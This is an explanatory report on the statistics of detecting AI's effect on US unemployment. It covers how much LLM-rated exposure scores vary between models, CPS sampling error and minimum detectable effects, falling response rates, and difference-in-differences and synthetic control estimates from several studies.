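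Exposure scores can also depend heavily on which AI model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave Eloundou's rating instructions and the same tasks to newer models. Average exposure varied 3.6-fold between models, from 14 to 51 per cent according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, and some models agreed on only 57 per cent of ratings. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. Estimates of labour market effects based on the scores varied 2.4-fold in size for individuals. For counties, one model's scores gave a clear negative effect, and another's gave a positive effect too small to distinguish from chance.

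Other researchers find that models' ratings agree much more on the order of occupations than on the level of exposure. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate British jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model, but the correlations between the models' rankings were 0.74 to 0.92. Dominski and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between their three models' rankings of tasks. Yin's team found much less agreement on rankings, possibly because Eloundou's method puts each task in one of four classes, so a small difference near the 50 per cent line can change a task's score from 0 to 1. Henseke's team asked for probabilities, and Dominski's asked for percentages on smaller parts of tasks, so the models' scores could differ by smaller amounts.

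Agreement between measures on how occupations rank helps most when a study compares more and less exposed jobs. Dominski and colleagues found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each 12-point rise in exposure. For a difference of the same relative size, the estimate was 10 per cent with Eloundou's score and 9 per cent with Felten's. It was 7 per cent with the post-2020 census codes and 10 per cent when every occupation counted equally. Their finding for young workers therefore doesn't depend on one measure, although all the measures compare office work with manual work.

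Scores based on use are less stable. Yin and Ogut changed only the source of usage data in an employment study. Using business instead of consumer conversations with Claude reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Adjusting for differences between each platform's users and the workforce shrank the estimate by 93 per cent with the Claude-based score and 42 per cent with the Copilot-based one.

The same scores can also be reliable for one question but not another. Henseke and colleagues found that the pay advantage of exposed British jobs shrank after 2022 whichever of the nine models supplied the ratings, though the decline had begun before ChatGPT. When they looked at job adverts and allowed for remote work, seven models' ratings pointed to more hiring in exposed occupations, while the other two pointed to slightly less.

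## Working out how small an effect the survey can detect

Researchers can sort workers by exposure and calculate an unemployment rate for each group. Each rate comes from a sample, so it differs by chance from the rate they would get by interviewing everyone, and the difference tends to be larger in smaller groups. If AI's effect is smaller than this chance variation, researchers will usually miss it.

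### The standard error of a rate

Suppose 3 per cent of the workers in some group are unemployed, and the survey reaches 2,000 of them. On average such a sample contains 60 unemployed people, but one may contain 52 and another 70. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. For a simple random sample it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the unemployment rate and n is the number of people in the sample. If p is 0.03 and n is 2,000, the standard error is 0.0038, or 0.38 percentage points. About 95 samples in 100 give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, or between 2.3 and 3.7 per cent.

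An estimate of a change includes the sampling errors of two samples. If the samples contain different people, the standard error of the change is √(0.38² + 0.38²), or about 0.54 points. The survey could therefore easily show a rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent when the true rate had not changed. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people.

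The CPS is not a simple random sample, because it covers whole households in selected areas. Neighbours often depend on the same employers, so their answers carry less information than those of people picked at random across the country. To allow for this, BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018), a guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives a modified formula, with rates in per cent:

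standard error = √((α + βy) ÷ y × p × (100 − p))

Here y is the number of people in the population the rate describes, such as the labour force. For a simple random sample, the formula would use the number of people each respondent represents instead of α + βy. BLS estimates α and β for each kind of statistic from the survey's actual design.

In the guide's example, 4 million men are unemployed in a population of 250 million, and the standard error is about 113,000. A simple random sample of 110,000 people would have a standard error of about 95,000. The survey's design therefore raises the error by roughly a fifth, though the ratio varies between statistics.

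The overlap between monthly samples reduces the standard error of a monthly change. If the survey interviewed entirely different people each month, that standard error would be 1.41 times that of a single month. Because most of the sample carries over, the factor is lower, and BLS puts it at 1.10 for the number of unemployed men. The standard errors in BLS's online database don't allow for overlap, so its *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* advises using them for comparisons over time only when the two months are at least 17 months apart, since no household can then be in both.

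### The margin on the national rate

BLS usually uses a 90 per cent confidence level, or a margin of 1.645 standard errors. Ballotpedia's *United States unemployment rate* quotes the BLS estimate that the monthly count of unemployed people has a 90 per cent chance of being within about 300,000 of what a full census would find. In a labour force of 171 million, that is about 0.18 percentage points on the unemployment rate.

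BLS's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* gives a margin of error of 0.21 percentage points for the one-month change in the unemployment rate in September 2025. The published rate rose from 4.3 to 4.4 per cent that month, but the unrounded rise was only 0.12 points, so BLS reported little change. From January 2024 to March 2026, only the monthly changes in February and July 2024 were statistically significant.

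The same caution applies to November 2026, when the unrounded rate fell 0.11 points to 4.03 per cent (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). That fall is about half the usual margin. The margin grows with unemployment, and is about 0.3 points at a rate of 6 per cent, according to BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note*.

Changes over several months are easier to tell from chance than one-month changes. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for changes of at least 0.3 percentage points over three months. It finds four significant three-month changes since the start of 2022: a fall early that year, and rises in October 2023, June and July 2024, and September 2025. The slow rise in unemployment after ChatGPT's release was therefore real, but the test doesn't show what caused it.

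### Three worked cases

A change that is just large enough to count as significant is not one that a study can reliably find. If the true change were exactly equal to the margin, chance would push the estimate below it about half the time. Researchers therefore calculate a minimum detectable effect, usually the change that would give a significant result in 80 per cent of samples. At 95 per cent confidence the rule is:

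minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

To use the rule, we need the number of respondents in each group. If 68 per cent of a sample of 110,000 people respond, and 62 per cent of them are in the labour force, about 46,000 people contribute to the national rate. The most exposed quarter of workers would account for about 11,500 of them. Roughly a fifth of the workers in the most exposed occupations are under 30, so there would be about 2,000 respondents in that group.

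The table compares one month with another at least 17 months later, so the two samples don't overlap. The standard errors assume simple random sampling, except in the last two columns, where they are a fifth larger to account for the survey's design. The rates are assumptions.

| Group | People in sample | Rate (%) | Standard error, one month | Standard error, change | Minimum detectable effect | Equivalent number of people |
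|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole labour force | 46,000 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 750,000 |
| Most exposed quarter | 11,500 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 320,000 |
| Under-30s in that quarter | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 135,000 |

In a narrower group, the unemployment rate has to change more before the survey can detect it, but fewer people have to lose their jobs. If 200,000 people lost their jobs, the national rate would barely move, but if all of them were exposed workers under 30, that group's rate would rise by about 2.7 points, which the survey would probably detect. Narrowing the group further soon becomes impractical. If a quarter of these 2,000 people were aged 22 to 25, their rate would have to double from 3 to 6 per cent before the survey could detect the change, even before allowing for the survey's design.

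Comparing two groups adds the second group's sampling error to the first's. Unemployment in the least exposed quarter of occupations was 5.4 per cent in 2023, and a higher rate has a larger standard error. The minimum detectable effect is about 1.25 percentage points for the gap between the most and least exposed quarters, compared with 0.76 for the most exposed quarter alone. Researchers accept the lower precision because the second group helps them remove the effects of recessions and other causes that affect everyone.

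### What averaging gains

Researchers can reduce the error by combining months, but a quarter does not contain three times as many people as a month, because most households answer more than once. A quarterly average would have a standard error 42 per cent smaller than a single month's if every answer were independent, but only about 12 per cent smaller if nobody's status ever changed. For the number of employed Black workers, BLS multiplies the monthly standard error by 0.86 to get the quarterly one, a reduction of 14 per cent. Averaging probably reduces the error more for unemployment, because people leave unemployment much faster than they leave employment.

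A year's data include many more new households, so by the same reasoning the minimum detectable effect would fall by between 44 and 71 per cent. In the comparison of two separate periods, it would fall from 1.8 points to between 0.5 and 1.0 for exposed workers under 30. But an annual average takes a year to collect and can't show which month a change began in.

Averaging works better for earnings, although only a quarter of the sample reports them each month, which reduces the 2,000 exposed under-30s to about 500. If the standard deviation of their weekly pay is 60 per cent of the average, the standard error is 60 ÷ √500, or 2.7 per cent, and the minimum detectable change between two separate months is about 11 per cent. Since nobody reports pay twice in the same calendar year, a year provides answers from about 6,000 different people, which lowers the minimum detectable change to about 3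 per cent.

For the whole exposed quarter of workers, the smallest detectable effect on earnings in annual data would be about 1.3 per cent. These earnings figures leave out clustering, so the true ones are somewhat larger. Workers would gain 2.2 per cent if employers passed on the full value of the time AI saves. A gain of that size might be detectable in annual data for exposed workers as a whole, but probably not for the young ones alone.

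### Falling response rates

Fewer households now agree to take part, so the sample is smaller than the design intended. *More than Missing Data*, an analysis for the Atlanta Fed by Miller and Pitts (2026), gives the response rate as 90 per cent in 2013 and 82 per cent in February 2020. The rate fell sharply in the pandemic, partly recovered, and then declined by more than two percentage points a year, dropping below 70 per cent in 2024.

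The St. Louis Fed compares February 2022 and June 2025, two months with similar unemployment. Between them, the response rate fell from 73.7 to 67.4 per cent, and the smallest statistically significant one-month change in the unemployment rate rose from 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points. The St. Louis Fed attributes this loss of precision to the lower response rate. However, a sample 9 per cent smaller should raise the standard error by only about 5 per cent, and the threshold rose by about 17 per cent, so the lower response rate probably explains only part of the increase.

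Justin McIllece, a BLS statistician, calculated in *The Effect of Declining Response Rates on CPS and LAUS Estimates* (2023) that if 36 per cent of households did not respond, a two-month average would be only as precise as a single month had been in 2003. At 48 per cent, it would take a three-month average. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026), BLS also used to require the survey to be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points to be statistically significant, but since April 2025 the requirement has been 0.3 points.

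Non-response can also bias the figures if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. GAO found studies showing little bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covered the years after 2021. Cai and Baker, in work reported by CEPR, a Washington research organisation, found a much larger effect. They found that unemployed people were more likely to be missing from later interviews, and correcting for missing people raised their estimate of the unemployment rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points from 2003 to 2019.

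A constant bias would cancel out when researchers compare the same group before and after 2022, but a bias that grows faster in one group than another would not. McIllece's figures show response rates falling faster among younger people, the group in which many researchers expect AI's effects to appear first.

### The missing month

According to Rodgers's *A Missing Piece*, an article from the IPUMS data project, the government shutdown of October 2025 left the only gap in the public monthly records since they began in January 1976. The Census Bureau did not collect the missing answers later.

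BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that BLS published no estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, and that its annual averages for that year cover 11 months, so they are not strictly comparable with other years. In November, the response rate fell to 64.0 per cent, the lowest on record. McIllece thought that at this level of non-response, one month's data would be worth half as much as in 2003. The change needed for significance rose from 0.21 to 0.26 points because of the low response, a change in the weighting and the two-month gap since the last interviews.

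Miller and Pitts found that the overall response rate had returned to its earlier trend by February 2026, but only because households recruited before the shutdown were answering at unusually high rates. Response rates for households recruited afterwards were below trend in 12 of 13 comparisons. The last households recruited before the shutdown leave the sample by January 2027, so the overall rate could fall again.

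Because of the gap, researchers cannot calculate individual pay growth over the year to October 2025 or October 2026. People whose fourth interview was due in October 2025 will have no answers from a year earlier to compare with those from October 2026, and people whose eighth was due in October 2025 have only their answers from October 2024. Researchers can still average the November and December records for late 2025. With a third of the answers missing, the standard error would be about 22 per cent larger than usual, and the average would miss any seasonal pattern particular to October.

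Studies of hiring have a similar problem because they follow people from one month to the next. Without October 2025 data, researchers can't link people's records from September to October or from October to November. Eight groups of households will have at most seven interviews instead of eight.

### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Suppose a study finds that unemployment among those 2,000 young exposed workers rose by 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.54. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 1.3. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers report no significant effect, but it also includes a rise from 3 to 4.2 per cent, which would be a serious deterioration. If AI had raised the group's unemployment by half a point, a study of this size would find a significant rise only about 15 times in 100.

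When a study finds no significant effect, its confidence interval shows which effects it can rule out. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, and they estimate that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to unexposed workers. They say that a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", with unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers doubling from 3 to 6 per cent, should be visible. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, the rate in that quarter would reach 43 per cent.

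One percentage point among the most exposed quarter is roughly 430,000 people, so their result does not rule out a substantial effect. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data to January 2026 and found that the gap moved 0.21 points against exposed workers, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58. They also ran a placebo test on an equally long period starting in November 2015, before generative AI was in use. The gap moved by 0.31 points, more than after ChatGPT's release.

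### Do the data exclude full displacement?

AI's effects are hard to detect in unemployment because people leave it quickly. In Meng and Chen's model, fewer than 3 in 100 jobs lost since ChatGPT's release would show up as unemployment in an average month. They therefore used employment for their main test, checking whether existing estimates rule out their extreme case, full displacement, in which all the time AI saves becomes lost jobs.

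They first estimate how much workers in each occupation use AI, assuming that the share of work time spent using it is proportional to the occupation's exposure score from Massenkoff and McCrory. To match the national average from the Real-Time Population Survey, an occupation's share has to be about 0.46 times its score. Workers in an occupation with a score of 0.5 would therefore use AI in about 23 per cent of their working hours.

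The second step links AI use to jobs:

change in log employment = −q × 0.46 × exposure score

The number q measures how strongly employment responds to AI use. If q is 0.36, an occupation that uses AI in 10 per cent of its hours loses about 3.6 per cent of its jobs.

That value is also the benchmark for full displacement, because workers reported saving about 0.36 hours for every hour in which they used AI during the period that Meng and Chen study.

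They then estimated the change in employment by using the CPS to repeat a comparison that the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, had made between more and less exposed occupations. From the first quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026, employment in the more exposed group rose by about 1.3 per cent relative to the less exposed group. The 95 per cent interval runs from a relative fall of about 5.0 per cent to a relative rise of 7.6 per cent.

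To calculate this interval, they redrew the list of occupations at random nearly two million times and recalculated the result each time. The interval therefore reflects chance differences in how particular occupations fared, as well as chance in which households the survey reached. The simple standard error formula covers only the second, so it can make a comparison of occupations look more precise than it is.

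The last step finds the largest q that fits the interval. The figures imply that the two groups' average scores differ by about 0.28, so the calculation is approximately:

largest q = 0.050 ÷ (0.46 × 0.28) = 0.39

This is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the data do not rule out full displacement. Full displacement would have cut the exposed group's relative employment by about 4.6 per cent, and the interval includes cuts of up to 5.0 per cent. The interval also includes no effect and a sizeable gain in jobs, and the central estimate is slightly positive, so the result is not evidence that displacement happened.

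The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is narrow, and small choices affect it. When Meng and Chen removed the 2015 to 2019 trend, the upper bound was 0.38. An earlier run of that version, with only 499 random redraws, had appeared to exclude full displacement. A second comparison, modelled on work by the economist Bharat Chandar and ending in early 2025, gave a bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

The weakest assumption is probably that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad occupational groups, Meng and Chen found that it rose only about a quarter as steeply, though that estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of individual occupations, the two groups would differ less in their AI use than the calculation assumes, and the data would rule out even less. The data would rule out full displacement only if AI use rose at least 10 per cent more steeply than in proportion to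 exposure. That is incompatible with Meng and Chen's national figures, because occupations with an exposure score of zero would then have negative hours of AI use.

The method also assumes that employment responds equally strongly to AI in every occupation, that no other trend affects the exposed group differently, and that people displaced from exposed jobs do not move into the comparison group. The figures for AI use cover workers aged 18 to 64, while the employment weights cover all ages. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they chose which occupations to include after seeing the results.

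They also tried a BLS survey that asks employers how many people they have in each occupation. Its data on 686 occupations could not exclude full displacement either. The standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 per cent for a result like theirs to exclude it. If the error depended only on the number of observations, that would take roughly four to eight times as much data.

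## Comparing unemployment in more and less exposed occupations

The simplest test is to group workers by exposure and compare how each group's unemployment rate changes over time. Eckhardt and Goldschlag did this with Felten's score. From 2022 to the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. In 2026, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of SIEPR extended the comparison using the same code. By then, unemployment had risen 0.77 points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

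Both charts count against the idea that AI had already put many people out of work, and the SIEPR economists attribute the similar rises to a generally weaker labour market. In the year or so between the charts, however, the unemployment rate rose by almost half a percentage point for the most exposed fifth and fell slightly for the least exposed fifth. That could be chance, since even a comparison of larger groups, each a quarter of the workforce, can easily miss a shift of that size.

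Other analyses of the same survey are less reassuring. In *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment*, a St. Louis Fed analysis, Ozkan and Sullivan (2025) compared the rise in each occupation's unemployment rate between 2022 and 2025 with how many of its workers used generative AI. The correlation was 0.57, according to Fortune (2025), with computer and mathematical jobs at the extreme end. Differences in AI use therefore statistically account for about a third of the variation in unemployment changes. The correlation doesn't show whether occupations that use more AI were already heading for higher unemployment before ChatGPT, and AI use can itself depend on the state of the job market.

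### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences estimate reduces such a chart to one number. It is the change in the exposed group's unemployment rate minus the change in the less exposed group's. The SIEPR figures give:

0.77 − 0.85 = −0.08

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's earlier figures give 0.30 − 0.94, or −0.64. Taken literally, that would mean AI had cut unemployment among the most exposed workers by 0.64 points by early 2025, which is hard to believe. The calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without AI the two rates would have risen by the same number of points.

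This comparison may fail because less exposed workers lose their jobs more often, so a general slowdown in hiring raises their unemployment rate by more points. Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo report average monthly flows since 2012 for four exposure groups in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026). In the least exposed group, 2.0 per cent of workers became unemployed each month and 27.7 per cent of unemployed people found work. In the most exposed group, the figures were 0.8 and 24.4 per cent.

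Suppose hiring slows for reasons unrelated to AI, and the chance of finding a job falls by a tenth in both groups. Steady-state unemployment is s / (s + f), where s is the job separation rate and f is the job-finding rate, so it rises from 6.7 to 7.4 per cent in the least exposed group and from 3.2 to 3.5 per cent in the most exposed. A difference-in-differences estimate would be about −0.35 points. If AI had meanwhile added 0.35 points to unemployment in the most exposed group, the estimate would be about zero despite that effect.

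In proportional terms, though, both rates in this example rise by roughly a tenth. The choice between percentage points and proportions can therefore determine the result. In 2023, the unemployment rates in Dominski's most and least exposed quarters were 2.3 and 5.4 per cent. If the most and least exposed fifths in the SIEPR figures had started at those rates, unemployment would have risen by about a third for the most exposed and a sixth for the least. Most studies still use points, partly because a small occupation often has no unemployed people in the sample, and a proportional change from zero is undefined.

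With hundreds of occupations and many months, researchers estimate the same quantity with a regression. Chen and colleagues used CPS records from January 2010 to August 2025 and this equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βWᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the unemployment rate of occupation i in month t. The term αᵢ covers whatever keeps an occupation's rate permanently high or low, and δₜ covers whatever moves every occupation's rate in a given month, such as a recession that hits all of them equally. Wᵢₜ is 1 for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. The coefficient of interest is β, the extra change in the unemployment rate of exposed occupations after the release, compared with less exposed ones.

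Chen's team scored each occupation by the share of its O\*NET tasks that appeared in a sample of conversations with Claude, and counted occupations above the median as exposed. Their estimate of β was 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2. Exposed occupations had averaged 4.1 per cent unemployment in the two years before ChatGPT, so a true effect of 1.2 points would be very large. The estimate is also six standard errors from zero, which is far too many to attribute to sampling error.

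### Looking at the years before

A standard error says nothing about whether the two groups were on parallel paths. An event study checks this by replacing the single β with a separate one for each month:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + Σₖ βₖDᵢₜₖ + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜₖ is 1 if occupation i is exposed and month t falls k months after ChatGPT's release, with negative k for earlier months. Researchers leave out the month just before the release, so each βₖ shows how the unemployment gap between the two groups differed from the gap in the omitted month. If the groups moved in parallel before the release, the βₖ for those months should stay near zero, while a steady slope in them is a pre-trend.

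Chen and colleagues found a clear pre-trend in unemployment and a smaller one in earnings, and they conclude that AI probably did not cause the 1.2-point rise in unemployment. The likely reason is that the long period before ChatGPT's release includes the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Less exposed workers had much higher unemployment in those years, so their rate had further to fall. Suppose their rate averaged 9 per cent before the release and 6 per cent afterwards, while the exposed group's rate fell from 5 to 3.2 per cent. The regression would show a 1.2-point rise in exposed occupations because unemployment there fell by 1.2 points less than in the other group.

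Dominski and colleagues report that during the pandemic, in the spring of 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the least exposed quarter of occupations and by about 5 points in the most exposed quarter. The two groups then recovered at different speeds until 2022, so any study that measures change from 2020 or 2021 will mix that recovery with any effects of AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison, which Anthropic published in March 2026, shows the same distortion. The gap in unemployment between more and less exposed workers jumped in the pandemic because less exposed people mostly work in person. The two groups' rates have moved largely together since, so they found no clear effect. The groups differ so much in pay and education that the main reason to use one as a guide to the other is that their rates moved similarly in the past.

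A pre-trend check can miss a drift large enough to bias the results. A drift of 0.2 points a year is easily lost in the survey's noise, but if the gap had been widening at that rate for some unrelated reason, it would widen by another 0.6 points in the three years after the release, about as much as many of the estimated effects. Chen's team also cite the economist Jonathan Roth's finding that relying on such a check can make the bias worse, because when there is a real drift, the samples that pass are disproportionately those in which chance has hidden it.

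### Placebo tests

Another check is to run the same calculation on a period when generative AI could not have had an effect. If the estimate for that period is as large as the one for the years since ChatGPT, the method can produce such results even when AI has no effect.

Meng and Chen's version of the Massenkoff and McCrory comparison failed in this way, because the gap moved more in the earlier period than after ChatGPT's release. Dominski and colleagues' placebo test compared each quarter from late 2021 to the third quarter of 2022 with the same quarter three years earlier, so that every period began before Covid and ended before ChatGPT. Their estimate was −0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.11.

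This shows that exposed occupations had no lasting advantage or disadvantage in unemployment just before ChatGPT's release, compared with three years earlier. It can't rule out that two influences cancelled out, such as an older upward drift and a favourable effect of the pandemic. It helps that Dominski's team also repeated the test, moving the three-year window forward one quarter at a time. But neighbouring windows share most of their data, so twenty of them provide much less evidence than twenty separate tests.

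### Synthetic difference-in-differences

When a pre-trend check fails, researchers can look for a better comparison group. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues published in 2021, builds one by giving more weight to the less exposed occupations whose past unemployment best matches that of exposed ones. The invented unemployment rates below, in per cent, show how this can change the result when there is a recession in year 2.

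| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Comparison A | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Comparison B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Comparison C | 8 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| Average of A, B and C | 5.3 | 9 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 | −2.0 |
| Half A, half B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

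Plain difference-in-differences uses the average of all three comparison occupations and gives −0.8 − (−2.0), or a relative rise of 1.2 points. Most of that comes from occupation C, which was hit hard by the recession and then recovered. An equal mix of A and B matches the exposed occupation exactly in all three earlier years. Compared with that mix, the relative rise is −0.8 − (−1.0), or 0.2 points.

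The method finds these weights by a calculation. It chooses weights of zero or more that add up to one, so as to minimise the sum over all earlier months of:

(exposed group's rate − weighted average of comparison rates)²

The method also weights the earlier months, choosing the combination that best predicts the comparison occupations' rates after the release. In the example, the years after AI look most like year 1, so year 1 would get almost all the weight and the recession years very little. Finally, the method runs the same regression as before, weighting each observation by both its occupation's weight and its month's weight.

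Chen and colleagues ran this separately for each exposed occupation and then averaged the results. Running it for all of them together would have required every occupation to appear in every month, excluding many small ones. Separate estimates also show how much occupations differ. Unemployment rose modestly in some and fell in others, with most changes close to zero. The average was 0.2 points, a sixth of the plain estimate from the same data.

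The smaller figure is more credible, but it also has weaknesses. If an occupation has 100 people in the monthly sample and a true unemployment rate of 4 per cent, chance alone typically moves its measured rate by about 2 percentage points. The weights may then match random swings that are unrelated to the occupation's later unemployment, although having more than 150 earlier months of data makes this less likely.

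The definition of exposure probably also biases the estimate towards zero. In Chen's data the most common score is zero and most of the others are low, so the above-median group includes many occupations in which AI affects only a few tasks. Averaging over half of all occupations would dilute any strong effect in the most exposed tenth. The study also uses November 2022 as the starting date for every occupation, though employers adopted the software at different times. Chen's team therefore describe their result as the average short-run response to ChatGPT becoming available.

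### Unemployment in the most exposed 4 per cent

Ahn and Carollo isolate a much smaller group by dividing workers at fixed levels of Eloundou's exposure score, as rated by GPT-4, instead of into equal-sized groups. The table shows the change in unemployment from the end of 2022 to May 2026, based on 12-month averages.

| Tasks exposed to AI | Share of labour force (%) | Typical jobs | Rise in unemployment rate (points) |
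|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 34 | Cashiers, cooks, janitors | 0.4 |
| 25–50% | 43 | Schoolteachers, truck drivers, nurses | 0.4 |
| 50–75% | 19 | Secretaries, accountants, customer service staff | 0.6 |
| 75% or more | 4 | Software developers, bookkeepers, data entry keyers | 1.4 |

Unemployment normally rises more in low-exposure jobs when the economy weakens, so Ahn and Carollo think the larger rise in the most exposed jobs probably reflects something specific to those workers, such as AI. The argument is reasonable, but software developers are one of the largest occupations in the most exposed group, and a slump in the software industry unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

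The table also helps explain why other studies find so little. The two most exposed groups together make up 23 per cent of the labour force, about the size of the exposed group in several other studies. Their combined unemployment rate rose by about 0.7 points, only 0.3 points more than in the rest of the workforce, and a difference that small would be hard to detect with most of the designs above. Even if AI caused all the extra unemployment in these two groups, it would have added less than 0.1 points to the national rate, or about 130,000 people.

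Most of the difference comes from job finding. The chance of moving from unemployment into work fell most for the most exposed group, while its rate of job loss rose only a little more than other groups' did. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas likewise found no pattern by exposure in moves from work into unemployment.

Ahn and Carollo then add a measure of adoption, the share of an industry's job adverts that ask for AI or machine-learning skills. Unemployment rose by just under one percentage point among workers with above-average exposure in industries with above-average adoption, who make up about a quarter of the labour force. It rose by about half a point among equally exposed workers in industries that adopted less. There would be less reason to expect this difference if exposure merely identified office jobs. But the high-adoption group includes many software firms, banks and consultancies,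 which may have had other reasons to cut hiring.

To check demand for these workers, they calculate labour market tightness, the number of job openings per unemployed person. A government survey of employers counts openings by industry but not by occupation, so they divide each industry's openings among occupations in proportion to online job adverts. They assign unemployed people to occupations based on where such people have recently found work, which avoids the distortions of the last-job rule. Since 2023, tightness has stayed below its pre-pandemic level for workers with high exposure and high adoption, while it has largely returned to that level for low-exposure workers. Tightness for the first group improved somewhat in early 2026.

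How a study treats people who have never worked, and so have no exposure score, affects the comparison more than any of these refinements. Ahn and Carollo estimate that people without a score account for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in national unemployment between November 2022 and May 2026. When they give each of these people a score based on similar people with little work history, unemployment in the least exposed group rises by 0.9 points instead of 0.4, which halves the gap with the most exposed group.

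They also estimate the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump. For each group, they separate slow trends in job loss and job finding from the ups and downs of the economy, then put the trends into the steady-state formula. They estimate that the natural rate has risen by about 0.2 points since ChatGPT's release, with considerable uncertainty. A separate calculation, based on how unequal people's chances of finding work have become, puts AI's contribution at 0.1 to 0.15 points. Both estimates are at least as large as the 0.1 points implied by a simple comparison of groups, and both depend on how well a statistical model can tell a lasting trend from a slump over only three and a half years.

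### Why one paper's estimate shrank

The first version of Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee's paper, released in July 2025, linked AI exposure to higher unemployment, and other researchers cited it as evidence of harm. The November 2026 version, with Boes as a third author, finds no clear link for workers as a whole. The table shows the main differences between the two versions.

| | July 2025 | November 2026 |
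|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | October 2022–March 2023 and October 2024–March 2025 | First half of 2023 and first half of 2026 |
| Who rated exposure | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rating whole tasks | Three newer models, rating parts of tasks |
| Rise in exposure measured | From older machine learning to chatbots that handle images | From older machine learning to agents |
| Occupations | 388 | 451 |
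| Weight of each occupation | Number of people in the sample | Employment at the start |
| Adjustments | Workforce make-up and type of task | Workforce make-up |
| Extra rise in unemployment | 0.64 points per 10 points of exposure (standard error 0.26) | 0.16 points per 12 points of exposure (standard error 0.12) |

Both versions ask whether unemployment rose more in occupations whose exposure rose more. The newer one uses this equation:

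ΔYₒₜ = βΔEₒ + γXₒ + δₜ + εₒₜ

ΔYₒₜ is the three-year change in the unemployment rate of occupation o, and ΔEₒ is the rise in its exposure score. Xₒ contains twelve characteristics of its workforce at the start, such as the shares who are women, under 30 or graduates, each with its own coefficient in γ. With these controls, β is based on comparisons between occupations with similar workers. Using changes removes permanent differences between occupations, as αᵢ does in Chen's regression.

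The 2025 result depended heavily on these adjustments. Without them, the estimate was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.18. Adjusting for the workforce raised it to 0.63, and adding the type of task left it almost unchanged. Such adjustments can be right, since graduates and non-graduates fared differently in those years. But the result appears only when comparing occupations with similar workforces, which the final figure alone does not show.

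The rise in unemployment also came at an odd time for an effect of AI. When Dominski and Lee split the two years, they found the rise in the first, when chatbots were new. In the second, as the tools improved and spread, the estimates were 0.03 points with one model's ratings and −0.04 with the other's. They suggested that AI might have caused disruption first and lasting job losses later, but declined to call any of their estimates causal.

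The periods, scores, weights and adjustments all changed together, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.16 cannot be attributed to any one of them. The two estimates also conflict less than they seem to, because their 95 per cent intervals (0.13 to 1.15 and −0.08 to 0.40) overlap, although a point of exposure may not mean the same on both scales. The newer estimate is more reliable, chiefly because its standard error is less than half as large and its placebo test gave a result near zero.

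The estimate of 0.16 points per standard deviation of exposure also agrees with the other careful comparisons. If exposure followed a bell curve, occupations above the median would score about 1.6 standard deviations higher on average than those below it, which would imply a gap of about 0.26 points. Chen's synthetic estimate for the same split was 0.2 points. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from independent studies, because both use the same survey and so share many of the same sampling errors.

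The average for all workers combines different results for people with and without a degree. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment rose by an extra 0.55 points for each 12 points of exposure, with a standard error of 0.20. Among people without a degree, the estimate was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.19. Unemployment also rose among workers aged 30 to 49, by 0.31 points, which is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

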